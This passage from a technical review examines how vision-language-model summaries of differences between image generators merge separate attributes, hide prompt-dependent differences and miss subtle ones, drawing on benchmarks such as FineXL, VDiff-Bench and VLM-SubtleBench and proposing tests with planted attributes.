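These models would need different fixes. Suppose a developer retrains A to remove the warm light but leaves the blur unchanged. "Cinematic" would still fit 50% of the images if warm light and blur had always appeared together, 25% if they had never appeared together, and none if there had been only warm light and no blur.

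A graded score like CLIP similarity doesn't solve the problem. CLIP may well score an image with both attributes higher than an image with one, but the AUROC compares A's images only with B's. If every image with either attribute scores above all of B's, and A's other images score like B's, the AUROC is 0.75 regardless of how A's images rank among themselves. Real CLIP scores are noisier, so the three AUROCs would probably differ a little, but nobody could identify the cause from a single AUROC.

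Scoring each attribute separately does tell the models apart. With the same perfect detector, the AUROCs are:

| Model A's images | "Warm light" | "Blur" | "Warm light and blur at once" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light and blur always together | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Light and blur never together | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.50 |
| Warm light only | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

This takes two yes-or-no questions per image, or 4,000 answers for 2,000 images, because the answers about light and blur also show which images have both. It is harder to notice that "cinematic" needs splitting. A ranked list doesn't show this and can even put the merged phrase first. When light and blur never occur together, "cinematic" scores 0.75, while the two accurate phrases score 0.625 each.

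### A difference that depends on the prompt

Suppose 5% of the prompts are about anger. Model A puts flames in 60% of its images for these prompts and in none of its other images, and model B never draws flames.

| Prompts | Flames, A | Flames, B | V | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger (5%) | 60% | 0% | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| All others (95%) | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0.50 |
| All prompts | 3% | 0% | 0.03 | 0.515 |

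An AUROC of 0.515 looks negligible, but a user who writes about anger will see flames more often than not. A model that drew flames in 3% of its images for every kind of prompt would also score 0.515. Unlike "cinematic", "flames" can't be split into more precise attributes here, so the set of prompts needs to be split instead.

A difference this small may not even be scored. A random sample of 20 of A's images contains no flames 54% of the time. With 100 images per set, the t-test may also discard the phrase, because three images with flames against none gives a p-value of about 0.08.

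Opposite differences can cancel out. If B also drew flames in 60% of its images for another 5% of prompts, say those about cooking, flames would appear in 3% of each model's images overall. V would be zero, and "flames" would count as false even though it describes two large differences. CompCon's score avoids this by counting only the prompts on which the first model's image fits the phrase better.

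The flames are modelled on those that Dunlap and colleagues found, along with the wet streets, in PixArt's images. A summary such as "a darker mood" would merge both the attributes and the prompts.

Another CompCon run used 252 prompts about people at work, with "man", "woman" or "person" swapped into the same sentence, as in "A woman who works as a baker". SDXL-Lightning tended to give glasses to women in white-collar jobs, but not to men in those jobs. The phrase "people with glasses" would merge the men with the women, and "women with glasses" would merge white-collar jobs with all the others. PixArt drew old men for traditional or manual professions, and men in general for creative and caring ones. The phrase "more men" would leave out both the age difference and the jobs affected.

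CompCon searches for the prompts that trigger a difference, and how well this works depends on the prompts it starts with. When it started with a broad set of short, abstract prompts written by language models, all the differences it found were about abstract ideas. The narrower prompts about jobs led to more specific descriptions. Dunlap and colleagues therefore recommend starting with mostly unambiguous prompts from a similar domain.

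Lotfian, Jalali and Farnia (2026), in *PromptSplit*, separate the prompts without using any words. They point out that comparing two models' outputs without the prompts blurs prompt-dependent differences into one aggregate. Comparing the models on each prompt separately would avoid this, but it takes many outputs per prompt. Their method keeps each output together with its prompt and defines the similarity of two such pairs as

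similarity of the prompts × similarity of the outputs

Two pictures of flames might have a similarity of 0.9. If both prompts are about anger and also have a similarity of 0.9, the product of the image and prompt similarities is 0.81. If one prompt is about anger and the other about a campfire, with a similarity of 0.2, the product is 0.18. Flames for anger and flames for camping therefore end up in separate groups. PromptSplit then looks for groups of prompt-image pairs that are much more common for one model than for the other, by computing the main eigenvectors of the difference between the two models' matrices.

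One example in PromptSplit compares two language models, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, on trivia questions. In one group, Qwen answers "Morgan Freeman" to four different questions about who plays a film or television character. In another, it answers "Franklin D. Roosevelt" to three of the four questions shown about American presidents. A summary written without the questions might report that Qwen names famous men more often, which would merge two different mistakes. PromptSplit returns the questions and answers, so someone still has to read them and describe the pattern.

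### FineXL: a separate score for each aspect

*Deciphering Personalization* (Wang and Gao, 2025) makes the most direct attempt to fix merging over attributes. It studies personalized image generators, which are models trained further on images in a particular style. Individuals have uploaded more than 80,000 such text-to-image models to the sharing site Hugging Face, often with little or no description of what the extra training changed. To choose one, users have to try them out or rely on a summary.

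Wang and Gao object that VLM summaries are mostly vague and merge separate changes. If training made a model's images both more vivid and more abstract, a VLM might call the result "a modern artistic style", and the user couldn't tell that two things had changed, or how much each had. This example doesn't show how often VLMs merge changes this way.

Their system, FineXL, returns a list of short concepts with a number for each. It works in four steps:

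1. The original and the personalized model draw an image for each of many prompts. FineXL subtracts the CLIP embedding of the original model's image from that of the personalized model's image and averages the results. This gives one arrow that represents the overall change.
2. GPT-4o looks at pairs of images and suggests concepts, which must be single adjectives or simple phrases. FineXL pools the suggestions from all the pairs.
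3. For each concept, FineXL embeds the prompts with and without the concept added and averages the difference. This gives an arrow for "vivid", another for "abstract" and so on. It keeps a concept only if its arrow is nearly at right angles to those already kept, so "vibrant" drops out if "vivid" is on the list.
4. FineXL looks for weights that make the concept arrows add up to the overall change, and adds concepts until the unexplained remainder is less than 20% of it. The weights are the levels.

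In an idealized version of the "cinematic" example, warm light and blur have arrows of length 1 at right angles, and every image with an attribute shifts by exactly that attribute's arrow. FineXL then gives warm light and blur weights of 0.5 and 0.5 if they always occur together, 0.25 and 0.25 if they never do, and 0.5 and 0 if only warm light occurs. These weights equal the rates in the table, so they distinguish the three models that had the same AUROC.

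The weights are averages, however, so they don't show which attributes appear together in the same image. A model with warm light in one half of its images and blur in the other half would also get 0.5 and 0.5. The average also runs over prompts, so flames that appear in 60% of images for 5% of prompts get a weight of 0.03. FineXL addresses merging over attributes but not over prompts.

FineXL's filter can reintroduce merging. "Cinematic" is a single adjective, so GPT-4o may suggest it. If its arrow lies halfway between the arrows for warm light and blur, its cosine with each is 0.71, and the filter may reject both of these more precise concepts as redundant when "cinematic" comes first in the list. With "cinematic" as the only concept, FineXL would give it a weight of 0.35 whether warm light and blur each appeared alone in 25% of the images or warm light appeared alone in 50%. The filter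 also adds up cosines with their signs, so a concept with a cosine of 0.5 to one arrow and −0.5 to another passes as if it were at right angles to both.

Arrow arithmetic holds only approximately in practice. Wang and Gao tested whether the arrow for a combination like "vibrant and abstract" is a weighted sum of the separate arrows. With CLIP, the cosine between the combination's arrow and the best weighted sum was 0.79, where 1 would be a perfect match. They also compared the text arrows with the changes between images that Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew with and without each concept, and found a cosine of 0.72.

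The list can also get long. On the synthetic images, limiting the remainder to 20% required 33 concepts. Allowing 40% cut this to nine and raised the error in judging levels only from 0.7 to 0.9. Perhaps nine concepts would suit most users better, since 33 numbers are hard to take in and many are presumably small.

### How well FineXL's levels hold up

Wang and Gao personalized generators, mainly Stable Diffusion 2.1, on three datasets of styled images. They used Stable Diffusion 3.5 to make the synthetic dataset, which has 400 images in 15 styles. The Style Transfer dataset has 2,500 images in 50 styles. WikiArt has 81,444 paintings by 129 artists. They used the 15 artists with the most paintings and treated each artist as one style.

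They ran two tests. For the first, they trained a model on one style and saved it at ten stages, from about 20 to 200 training steps. Each method had to put the ten versions in order, and the error is the average distance between a version's true rank and its estimated rank. For the second, they mixed training images from two styles in six different proportions, and each method had to identify the mixture. The cells give the error in ranks, where lower is better, followed by the share of mixtures identified:

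| Method | Synthetic | Style Transfer | WikiArt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o asked directly | 2.2 / 72% | 2.1 / 61% | 2.5 / 67% |
| Diff Caption | 3.1 / 56% | 3.7 / 39% | 3.3 / 44% |
| Chg2Cap | 3.0 / 50% | 3.3 / 44% | 2.7 / 44% |
| VisDiff | 1.6 / 78% | 2.5 / 89% | 2.2 / 83% |
| GSCLIP | 1.8 / 78% | 2.6 / 83% | 2.5 / 72% |
| FineXL | 0.7 / 94% | 1.6 / 94% | 1.4 / 89% |

Diff Caption and Chg2Cap describe the difference between two single images. Their ordering of the versions was close to random guessing, which would give an average error of 3.3 ranks and identify 17% of the mixtures.

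FineXL has the best score on every dataset, but its lead on the real-world datasets is smaller than the paper claims. The 56% gain is the drop from VisDiff's 1.6 to FineXL's 0.7 on the synthetic images. Wang and Gao write that this gain also holds for the real-world datasets, but there the drop from the best alternative is 24% (Style Transfer) and 36% (WikiArt).

The FineXL paper claims to cut the error for mixtures by at least half, but the cut is 75% on the synthetic images, 50% on Style Transfer and only 33% on WikiArt. All the accuracies are multiples of 1/18, which suggests 18 test cases per dataset. If so, FineXL beat VisDiff by three cases on the synthetic images and one on each of the other two datasets, too few to establish a difference.

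The ranking test also puts the other methods at a disadvantage. GPT-4o had to turn their text into a level from 1 to 10, and if the text has no words like "slightly" or "very", the level may be arbitrary. VisDiff's phrases leave out degree by design, but its AUROC would probably rise as the style became stronger, so ranking the versions by AUROC would have been fairer. With only three levels to tell apart, VisDiff and FineXL had the same error, 0.2.

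Neither test measures merging very well. One painter's style combines palette, brushwork and subject, so more training on it strengthens several attributes together. A method can rank the versions correctly without separating those attributes. For the mixtures, GPT-4o had to place each summary on a scale for each of the two styles, so it seems to have needed to know in advance which two were involved. VisDiff identified 78% to 89% of the mixtures this way, which is hard to reconcile with the complaint that such summaries can't distinguish one aspect from another.

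In a smaller test with a single, clear attribute, Wang and Gao used an editing tool to add a moustache to faces at increasing strengths. At settings of 3, 5, 7 and 9, the weight for "mustache" was 0.34, 0.83, 0.87 and 0.90. The weight increases with the setting, but most of the increase comes between 3 and 5. A weight can therefore show which of two models has more of an attribute, but not how much more.

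### What a match among 15 descriptions shows

FineXL can only assign weights to concepts that its VLM suggests, so Wang and Gao also tested three VLMs on the 15 synthetic styles. Each VLM named concepts for a style, and a language model then matched them to the correct style description among 5, 10 or 15 alternatives.

| VLM | 5 alternatives | 10 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
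| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 100% | 86.7% | 66.7% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 93.3% | 80.0% | 80.0% |

With 15 styles, 93.3% is 14 correct matches and 66.7% is 10. Guessing among 15 would get one right on average, so all three VLMs clearly picked up something about the styles. (All three are old and weak by the standards of 2026.)

A match shows only that the concepts fit the right description better than the other options. If only one of the 15 styles is a cartoon, "playful" may be enough to find it. Adding options makes the test stricter, but slowly. Suppose a description fits three of the 15 styles equally well and the matching model picks one of those at random. If the options are selected randomly, the model would still be right 74% of the time with five options, 49% with ten and 33% with all 15. Llama's perfect score with five options was therefore weak evidence of precision, as its drop to 67% confirms.

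A merged phrase can pass even with 15 alternatives. "A modern artistic style" could be enough to identify the vivid and abstract style if the other 14 are sketches, cartoons and old photographs. Detecting merging would require including one style that is vivid but not abstract and another that is abstract but not vivid. A correct match would then require the VLM's description to include both attributes.

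*VDiff-Bench* (2026) uses alternatives of roughly this kind for differences between two individual images. A model has to choose the right answer, so scoring requires no judge. The wrong answers, which people checked, are plausible but don't fit the change in the images. The same format would work for sets of images, provided each wrong answer got one attribute right and the other wrong.

### Benchmarks with one difference per pair

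VisDiffBench can't measure merging, because its pairs were designed to differ in only one way, which leaves a system nothing to merge. When Dunlap and colleagues asked GPT-4 for pairs of descriptions, they told it to include just one difference and gave "Mountains in winter" and "Beaches in summer" as a pair to avoid, since both the scene and the season change. Having a single difference makes marking easier, because there is one right answer.

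Some pairs with two differences remain. "Men playing basketball" and "Women playing volleyball" differ in sex and sport, and "Stars in the night sky" and "Clouds in the day sky" differ in the object and the time of day. These pairs don't help much. Every image in the first set should show both men and basketball, so no system has to estimate a separate rate for each attribute. The answer key is also a single description, and an answer that mentions only men may get half a mark for being too broad, so the marks don't distinguish a missing attribute from one described too broadly.

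The driving benchmark by Truetsch and colleagues also has one correct description per pair. ID² adds one attribute at a time, but two of its 60 differences could be combined into a harder test. Both use prompts about the same children's cartoons and Disney Channel films. One adds "horror adaptation" and the other adds "angry facial expressions". Adding each attribute to some of the images in a single set would show whether a system reports both or merges them into something like "scary cartoons".

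Nobody knows how often difference summaries merge separate differences. The evidence consists of examples and the possibility that a ranker may score merged descriptions higher.

### Why "one concept only" is not enough

Dunlap and colleagues tell GPT-4 not to list more than one concept in a phrase, but it often does. In their comparison of memorable and forgettable photographs, 26 of the 50 best phrases contain "and" or "or". Many of these harmlessly join near-synonyms, like "silly or humorous elements". But "close-up of objects or body parts" and "sunset or nighttime scenes" each cover two kinds of picture that could vary independently.

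A program could find these phrases by searching for "and" and "or", then score the two halves separately. It would miss "cinematic", which is grammatically a single concept. The instruction may even make merging harder to notice, because its examples replace a list with its category, and readers can at least count the items in a list.

People can also merge phrases when they write up the results. VisDiff returned "vibrant colors" and "strong contrast in colors" as separate phrases for the two versions of Stable Diffusion. The paper's text joins them as "vibrant and contrasting colors" but supports the claim only with a measurement of saturation.

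Removing near-duplicates makes a list easier to read, but it doesn't split a phrase that covers two differences. VisDiff's list for forgettable photographs includes "cityscapes", "urban cityscapes" and "Cityscapes and urban environments", and dropping two of these would help the reader. But if a list contained "cinematic", "warm light" and "blurred background", a language model told to remove similar entries might keep "cinematic" and delete the two phrases that a reader needs.

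Asking for more phrases also has limits. Riccio and colleagues found that requesting 30 differences at once produced meaningless answers, so they asked for 15 in each of two rounds. A longer list also doesn't show whether its phrases describe separate differences. "Warm light" and "blurred background" may describe the same images, and the only way to tell is to count the images that have both.

### A test with two planted attributes

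A benchmark for merging would have to plant two attributes in the same set of images at independent rates and ask for both rates. ID² already provides most of the method. Take 1,000 prompts and let one image generator draw set B from them unchanged. For set A, add warm light to each prompt with a probability of 50% and, by a separate random draw, a blurred background with a probability of 20%. If the generator follows the prompts and adds neither attribute unasked, set A should contain about:

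| | Blur | No blur |
|---|---|---|
| Warm light | 100 | 400 |
| No warm light | 100 | 400 |

The system under test receives the images and the original prompts, and must name each attribute and estimate how often it appears in each set. The correct answer for A is warm light in 50% of images and blur in 20%. "Cinematic, 60%" is true, but it merges the two attributes and would get no credit for either rate. With 1,000 images, a rate of 20% has a sampling error of about plus or minus 2.5 points, so sampling error would not explain an estimate of 40%.

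Changing one rate at a time tests whether the system separates the attributes. If blur goes from 20% to 60% while warm light stays at 50%, the share of "cinematic" images rises from 60% to 80%, but the system's estimate for warm light should not change. If that estimate also rises, the system is partly counting blur as warm light. Some sets should contain only one of the attributes, to catch a system that reports blur whenever it finds warm light because the two often occur together in photographs.

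The planned rates are unreliable because a generator may leave out requested blur, or add blur unasked when a prompt mentions warm light. People therefore need to count how often warm light and blur appear in a sample of the finished images, and the benchmark should use those counts. It should also include pairs of attributes with no common name, such as white borders and wet pavement. If systems merge warm light with blur but report borders and pavement separately, the likely cause is that a convenient word like "cinematic" exists for the first pair.

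Testing for merging over prompts needs only a small change. The tester adds warm light for 60% of portrait prompts and no others, then asks for the attribute, the kind of prompt and the rate within that kind. If portraits are 5% of all prompts, "warm light, 3%" would be correct over the whole set but would miss the link to portraits.

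## Missed differences: what vision-language models do not see

Suppose model B renders skin more smoothly than model A, and a VLM compares fifty pairs of their portraits without mentioning skin. The VLM may have detected the smoothness but reported the clothes and backgrounds instead, or summarized it as "a softer look". In that case, a better question might get the VLM to mention it. But if the VLM never detected the smoothness, rewording the summary won't help.

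When a VLM's free description omits a difference between two images, the VLM may have failed to see the difference or seen it without mentioning it. A forced-choice question can tell these cases apart because it names the difference. For example, the VLM gets two portraits and picks one of four statements: the skin is smoother in the second, there is no difference, or one of two false claims. If it picks correctly far more often than chance over many pairs, it can detect smoothness but didn't mention it in the description. If it does no better than guessing, it probably didn't see the difference.

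Scores on such questions need a correction for lucky guesses. If a model either knows the answer or guesses blindly, then

share known = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

With four options, an accuracy of 62.5% means the model knew half the answers.

The question also indicates what to look for, so a correct answer shows that the VLM can detect the difference when directed to it, which is easier than finding it without that help.

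### Ten kinds of difference, with people for comparison

Kim, Lee and Park (2026), in *VLM-SubtleBench*, published about 13,000 questions on pairs of very similar images. The pairs cover everyday scenes, games, aerial views, factory parts, chest X-rays and simple drawn shapes. Some are two frames of one video, and others are a photograph and a copy in which an image editor changed one object. People answered a random tenth of the questions. GPT-5-thinking had the highest average of the twelve VLMs tested:

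| What differs | Chance | People | GPT-5-thinking | Share known, GPT-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute (colour, size) | 35.9% | 92.0% | 83.6% | 74% |
| State (peeled, cracked) | 50.0% | 93.0% | 80.7% | 61% |
| Emotion | 50.0% | 93.0% | 93.1% | 86% |
| Order in time | 50.0% | 93.0% | 60.2% | 20% |
| Spatial arrangement | 36.6% | 95.0% | 59.9% | 37% |
| Existence of an object | 23.2% | 97.0% | 85.4% | 81% |
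| Quantity | 48.9% | 97.0% | 79.9% | 61% |
| Image quality | 50.0% | 99.0% | 84.8% | 70% |
| Viewpoint | 42.1% | 98.0% | 68.5% | 46% |
| Action | 50.0% | 98.0% | 84.9% | 70% |
| Average | 43.3% | 95.5% | 77.8% | 61% |

Arrangement and viewpoint matter when comparing image generators, though order in time does not. One generator may put its subjects off-centre or draw them from lower down. The low scores on arrangement and viewpoint come only partly from unseen differences, because many of the questions ask which way an object or the camera moved, and a VLM can notice the movement but get the direction wrong.

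Image quality is a cleaner test of whether VLMs miss differences that people can see. Annotators chose the best and worst of ten frames from a video, judging by blur, noise, overexposure and compression. People were right 99% of the time, but the best VLM on this type of comparison, o3, was right only 87.6% of the time.

Kim and colleagues also had people write descriptions of the difference for about 1,200 pairs, and used a language model to score the VLMs' descriptions against them. GPT-5-thinking scored 43.0, well below the 61% of choice questions it could apparently answer without guessing. Some of that gap probably comes from differences the model detected but didn't mention. However, the two scores aren't on the same scale, and people had to note only one difference per pair, so a VLM could lose marks for describing another real one.

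One prompting experiment gives more direct evidence that free description misses differences. GPT-5-main first described the differences relevant to the question, then answered it with access to both images and its own description. Its accuracy on quantity fell from 72.6% to 66.4%, although its accuracy on existence rose from 75.4% to 81.3%. Kim and colleagues found that the model often wrote "no difference" in the first step and then answered wrongly, despite still having the images.

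### How large a change has to be

Kim and colleagues used drawn shapes to vary one thing at a time, with 100 pairs per setting. They ran these tests only on GPT-4o. That model is old and well behind GPT-5-thinking (61.6% on average), but it is the VLM that CompCon used to propose attributes.

- When one object changed in brightness, GPT-4o needed a shift of roughly 25% to score above 70%. At 5% it was close to guessing, which would give 25%.
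- When one object disappeared, it was almost always right with four or fewer objects in the scene, but below 60% with more than 32.
- When the number of objects changed by one, accuracy was nearly 80% with five objects and close to 60% with ten or more, where guessing gives 50%.
- When the camera moved, accuracy became stable only at a shift of about 27% of the image's height. More objects helped here, presumably because they gave more points of reference.

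If saturation behaves like brightness, GPT-4o would have missed the 2% to 5% shift between the two versions of Stable Diffusion in any single pair of images. Crowded pictures are also a problem, since a street scene can easily contain more than 32 objects.

### Answering "no difference"

*VDiff-Bench* has 1,756 four-choice questions on 1,543 pairs, and every question includes the option that the two images are the same. That option is always wrong. Semantic changes affect things in the scene, such as an object's position or colour. Low-level changes affect noise, texture, lighting or the colour of the whole image. (Changes to written text are counted separately.) Here are the four VLMs with the largest gaps between the two groups, below three that did well:

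| Model | Semantic | Low-level | "No difference" on low-level questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.5% | 90.0% | 2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 88.8% | 88.8% | 5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.5% | 85.1% | 9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.0% | 40.7% | 48% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 70.6% | 33.3% | 51% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 69.7% | 16.0% | 76% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 52.5% | 8.7% | 81% |

The gaps for the last four models run from 37.2 to 53.8 points. Size explains part of this, since three of the four have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, but the fourth, Grok 4.3, is a large commercial model. Gemini 3.5 Flash, Doubao Seed 1.6 Vision and Kimi K3 scored above 80% on both groups. The low-level changes are therefore detectable, and low scores on them are due to the VLM rather than the images.

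Two of the scores are well below the 25% expected from blind guessing. A VLM that can't detect a change reasonably concludes that the images are identical instead of guessing among the four options. A VLM might also detect a little grain but not count it as a difference. The benchmark can't separate these cases because it has no identical pairs and no version of the questions without the "no difference" option. Without identical pairs, it also never penalizes a VLM for reporting a difference where there is none, a serious fault in a tool for comparing image models.

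The semantic scores may be slightly inflated. Choosing answers by their capitalization and punctuation alone scored 61.2% on objects that appear or disappear and 57.6% on position. The same method scored 31% to 33% on noise, texture and lighting, and 27% on whole-image colour, so the low-level scores don't have this problem.

Grok 4.3 detected some kinds of change much better than others. It identified 87.1% of the whole-image colour changes, none of which moved a colour channel by more than 12 levels out of 255, but only 15.3% of the texture changes and 5.3% of the noise. This may be because something in the system shrinks the image first. Averaging each block of 4 × 4 pixels, for example, would cut random noise to a quarter of its strength and leave a colour cast unchanged. Nobody has tested this explanation, but a user could easily do so by sending small crops at full resolution. Shrinking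 wouldn't explain the results for Qwen3-VL-8B, which did better on noise (45.3%) than on whole-image colour (21.8%).

### When the VLM must also locate the change

If a VLM marks where a change is, the user can check it. Mu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MinCU*, built 2,000 test pairs in which an image editor replaced, added, removed or moved an object, or changed one of its attributes or the number of objects. The VLM has to describe the change, name the object, and draw a box around the region in both images. An answer counts only if the name matches, the description is similar enough to the reference, and the area shared by the predicted and true boxes is at least half their combined area.

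The resulting score runs from 0 to 100. Qwen3-VL-30B scored 51.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro 42.9 and GPT-5.4 only 19.6. Most of GPT-5.4's failures are more likely to be badly placed boxes than unseen changes, because its descriptions averaged 89.1 on the text measure, above the pass mark of 85. That mark is also lenient, since a model with an overall score of 0.3 still averaged 84.2.

Fine-tuning the small Qwen3-VL-2B on about 8,000 similar pairs raised its score from 13.3 to 72.8. The score rose to 82.9 when the model also had to name the changed object and mark a rough location before writing the description. The training and test pairs came from the same editing process, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with the answer format and the kind of edit.

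Even the trained model had trouble with very small changes. In one pair, the editor had removed an earring, but the model reported that a bouquet was gone. When a model misses a difference, its summary can make a false statement about something larger instead of just omitting the change.

### Details that have no name

Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLMs Need Words*, propose that such failures occur because a VLM compares two images mainly by turning their contents into words and comparing the words. This works for named things such as a star or a bicycle pedal, but fails for details that have no name, even when the model's internal representation of the image contains them.

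In the tests, a VLM must match a marked item in one image to one of four candidates in another. Some items have common names, such as a bicycle's pedal, and others don't, such as the joint between two particular tubes of its frame. Other tests make the same contrast between stars or circles and random squiggles, and between celebrities and invented faces.

A VLM splits an image into patches and represents each as a list of numbers, which its language model then processes. Shahgir and colleagues also compared these numbers directly, without using the VLM's answer, and picked whichever of the four candidates was most similar to the marked item. For Qwen3-VL-8B, each cell gives the accuracy of the model's answers (direct or with step-by-step reasoning, whichever was better), followed by the accuracy of this comparison. Guessing would give 25%.

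| Items | With a name | Without a name |
|---|---|---|
| Points on real objects | 65.3% / 68.6% | 47.9% / 61.6% |
| Drawn shapes | 99.9% / 100% | 57.1% / 86.1% |
| Faces | 85.2% / 92.8% | 65.7% / 74.1% |

For squiggles, the internal comparison scores 29 points higher than the model's answer, so the model had much of the information but didn't use it in its answer. The figures come from the best-performing layer, which inflates them slightly. For faces, the gap is about 8 points with or without a name, which gives the theory little support at this model size. The support was clearer in the 2B version, with gaps of 20 and 30 points.

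A vision-language model can fail a forced-choice question because the numbers that encode the image lack the relevant detail, or because the language model doesn't use the detail they contain. These causes need different fixes, even though they produce the same summary.

Reasoning in words can make a vision-language model less accurate. When Qwen3-VL-8B reasoned step by step about squiggles, its accuracy fell from 57.1% to 37.7%. In one example, the 2B version matched two squiggles by a "roof-like" top.

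### Is the missing name the cause?

Shahgir and colleagues have two kinds of evidence that names are what matters. One comes from the logit lens, a technique that shows which word a model would produce if it stopped at a given layer. In one model, the words for part of a star changed from "triangle" and "pointed" to "star" at later layers, and the word for a squiggle was "legs".

The stronger evidence comes from an intervention in which two small VLMs were taught names for ten squiggles. The training used single images, so the models never practised comparing two. Qwen3-VL-2B's accuracy on the matching task rose from 29.0% to 86.0% when the names were ordinary nouns such as "brick", 70.2% with human names and 62.8% with random strings. Gemma3-4B's accuracy rose from 30.5% to between 41.0% and 65.1%, with random strings working best. After this training, the Qwen model's reasoning consisted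 of identifying both shapes as bricks.

This doesn't quite isolate the effect of naming. The training also made the models familiar with those ten squiggles, and Qwen's internal comparison improved along with the answers. A control group would see the same images equally often in a task without names.

Names were also unnecessary. The team trained Qwen3-VL-2B directly on matching squiggles, using 1,000 pairs, and it then scored 98.7% on new squiggles of the same complexity. Without any training on mazes, it scored above 99% on simple ones but only 63% on the most complex. The training improved free description only slightly. When the model described the change between two simple rendered scenes, a judge's average score for its descriptions rose from 4.5 to 5.1 out of 10.

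A related approach leaves the comparison to a specialized network and supplements it with text. In *Leveraging Textual Compositional Reasoning for Robust Change Captioning*, Park, Park and colleagues (2025) added a VLM's description of each image to three systems trained to describe changes. The systems' scores on METEOR, which measures overlap with reference captions, rose modestly, by 1.3 to 2.2 points from a base of about 41, again on simple rendered scenes.

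The naming theory only partly fits the low-level failures in *VDiff-Bench*. "Noisier" and "smoother" are ordinary words, and the answer options supply them. But if a VLM reduces each portrait to something like "a woman with blonde hair, smiling", the two descriptions are identical, and it would answer "no difference". Neither paper tests this explanation, and Shahgir and colleagues studied only open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. Some much larger models identified the noise in every pair.

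### From edited pairs to two image generators

The benchmark's texture questions resemble the example of smoother skin. They use photographs of faces in which fine details, mostly on the skin, were blurred to create a plastic look. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognized 87.6% of the texture changes, while InternVL3.5-8B recognized 3.4%. If two generators differed mainly in how they render skin, the choice of VLM could determine whether the summary mentioned that difference.

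An artist's style is another close parallel, because it combines brushwork, colour and composition. Shahgir and colleagues asked VLMs to pick which of four paintings was by the same artist as a reference. With step-by-step reasoning, Qwen3-VL-8B was right 73.0% of the time for painters it could name and 37.2% for those it could not. The lower figure is more relevant here, because a new generator's look has no painter's name attached. Part of the gap may arise because the unfamiliar painters are harder to tell apart, as the accuracy of the internal comparison also fell, from 68.2% to 51.2%.

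Pairs from two generators are harder in one important way. In most of these benchmarks the images match almost everywhere, so any difference is the answer, but two generators given the same prompt draw different people in different rooms. The VLM won't conclude that nothing differs, but it will have dozens of obvious differences to report before it gets to the grain or the sharpness. The missing earring suggests that it may leave those out. However, the benchmark changes are deliberately subtle, and the differences between two generators may be stronger.

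Two generators can also differ in where they place their subjects. While a single edited pair can show that a cup has moved left, a difference in placement between generators is an average over many prompts, so no single pair of images can show that B's subjects generally sit further left than A's.

### What more pairs can and can't fix

All these scores are for single pairs, whereas a difference summary rests on many. If the VLM mentions a difference in a share p of pairs, independently each time, the chance that it does so at least once in n pairs is

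1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A VLM that misses a difference in four out of five image pairs would still have a 99% chance of mentioning it at least once across 20 pairs, assuming the misses are independent.

But a score of 20% can also mean that the VLM always detects one difference in five and never detects the other four, even after seeing 20 pairs. Benchmark averages don't show which of these is true.

The noise questions in *VDiff-Bench* repeat the same change, at the same strength, on 150 different faces. Ten of the eleven models scored either above 89% or below 8%. Five made no mistakes, while Grok 4.3 was right on 8 faces and InternVL3.5-8B on 5. If misses were mostly random, many models should have scored somewhere in the middle. The misses therefore seem systematic, and adding more portraits would do little to correct them.

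Errors also accumulate with repetition. On the noise questions, Grok 4.3 chose a false statement about 15% of the time, three times as often as the true one. If free descriptions had the same rates, 100 pairs would yield about five mentions of noise and 15 false claims. The noise could still stand out if the false claims were all different, but not if many were about the same thing, such as hair colour.

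Many pairs are more useful when the VLM has a weak signal and someone asks about it by name. Suppose the question is which of two pictures is brighter, with the order of the pictures randomized, and the VLM is right in a share q of cases. The number of pairs needed to put the result two standard errors above chance is about

n = 1 / (q − 0.5)²

This requires 100 pairs if q = 0.6 and 2,500 if q = 0.52. If q is exactly 0.5, no number of pairs is enough. GPT-4o's near-chance results for small brightness changes don't show whether q is exactly 0.5 or only close to it, because 100 pairs leave a margin of error of about 9 points either way.

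VisDiff's ranker pools weak signals in a similar way, but only for phrases the proposer has already suggested. The large number of images therefore helps least at the proposal stage, where systematic misses do the most harm.

A direct test would take two sets of portraits from the same generator, smooth the skin in one set, and have a VLM summarize the differences using increasing numbers of pairs. If the share of summaries that mention skin rises steadily with the number of pairs, the misses are mostly random. If it stays near zero, they are systematic, and switching to a different VLM would help more than adding pictures. Grok 4.3 and Qwen3-VL-8B have nearly opposite weaknesses in noise and colour, so even a second, weaker VLM might catch something the first misses.

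A short program can measure noise, sharpness and brightness on every picture, much as the edge detector counted white borders, so users don't need a VLM for these. For differences that nobody has thought to measure, a classifier trained on image embeddings can at least show that the summary is incomplete. If the classifier separates new pictures from A and B much better than all the phrases in the summary do together, the two models differ in some way that the summary leaves out.

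## From a true description to an explanation of the model

Suppose a summary avoids all five faults, and its first phrase really does separate model A's images from model B's. That is still only a fact about two piles of images. Turning it into a statement about the models takes five further premises:

1. The prompts are representative of the ones the statement covers.
2. The phrase is true of more of A's images, and CLIP isn't just scoring them higher for some other reason.
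3. The attribute that the phrase names differs, not something that tends to come with it.
4. The difference comes from the model, not from the sampling settings.
5. Someone who reads the phrase can predict what the models will do with a new prompt.

A phrase can meet most of these criteria and still give the wrong explanation. If someone ran model A with a setting that deepens colours, "vibrant colours" would be true and precise, and it would correctly predict that person's next image. But the vibrant colours would come from the setting rather than the model.

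### Stable Diffusion 1 and 2

Dunlap and colleagues compared versions 1.4 and 2.1 of Stable Diffusion. VisDiff proposed its phrases from images for PartiPrompts, a collection of about 1,600 test prompts. CLIP then scored the phrases again on images for 10,000 prompts from DiffusionDB, which Stable Diffusion's users wrote. These were the top five:

| More true of version 2 | AUROC, PartiPrompts | AUROC, DiffusionDB | Measurement without CLIP |
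|---|---|---|---|
| Vibrant colors | 0.72 | 0.70 | Average saturation |
| Colorful and dynamic collages of shapes or items | 0.70 | 0.71 | None |
| Strong contrast in colors | 0.68 | 0.68 | None |
| Reflective surfaces | 0.68 | 0.68 | None |
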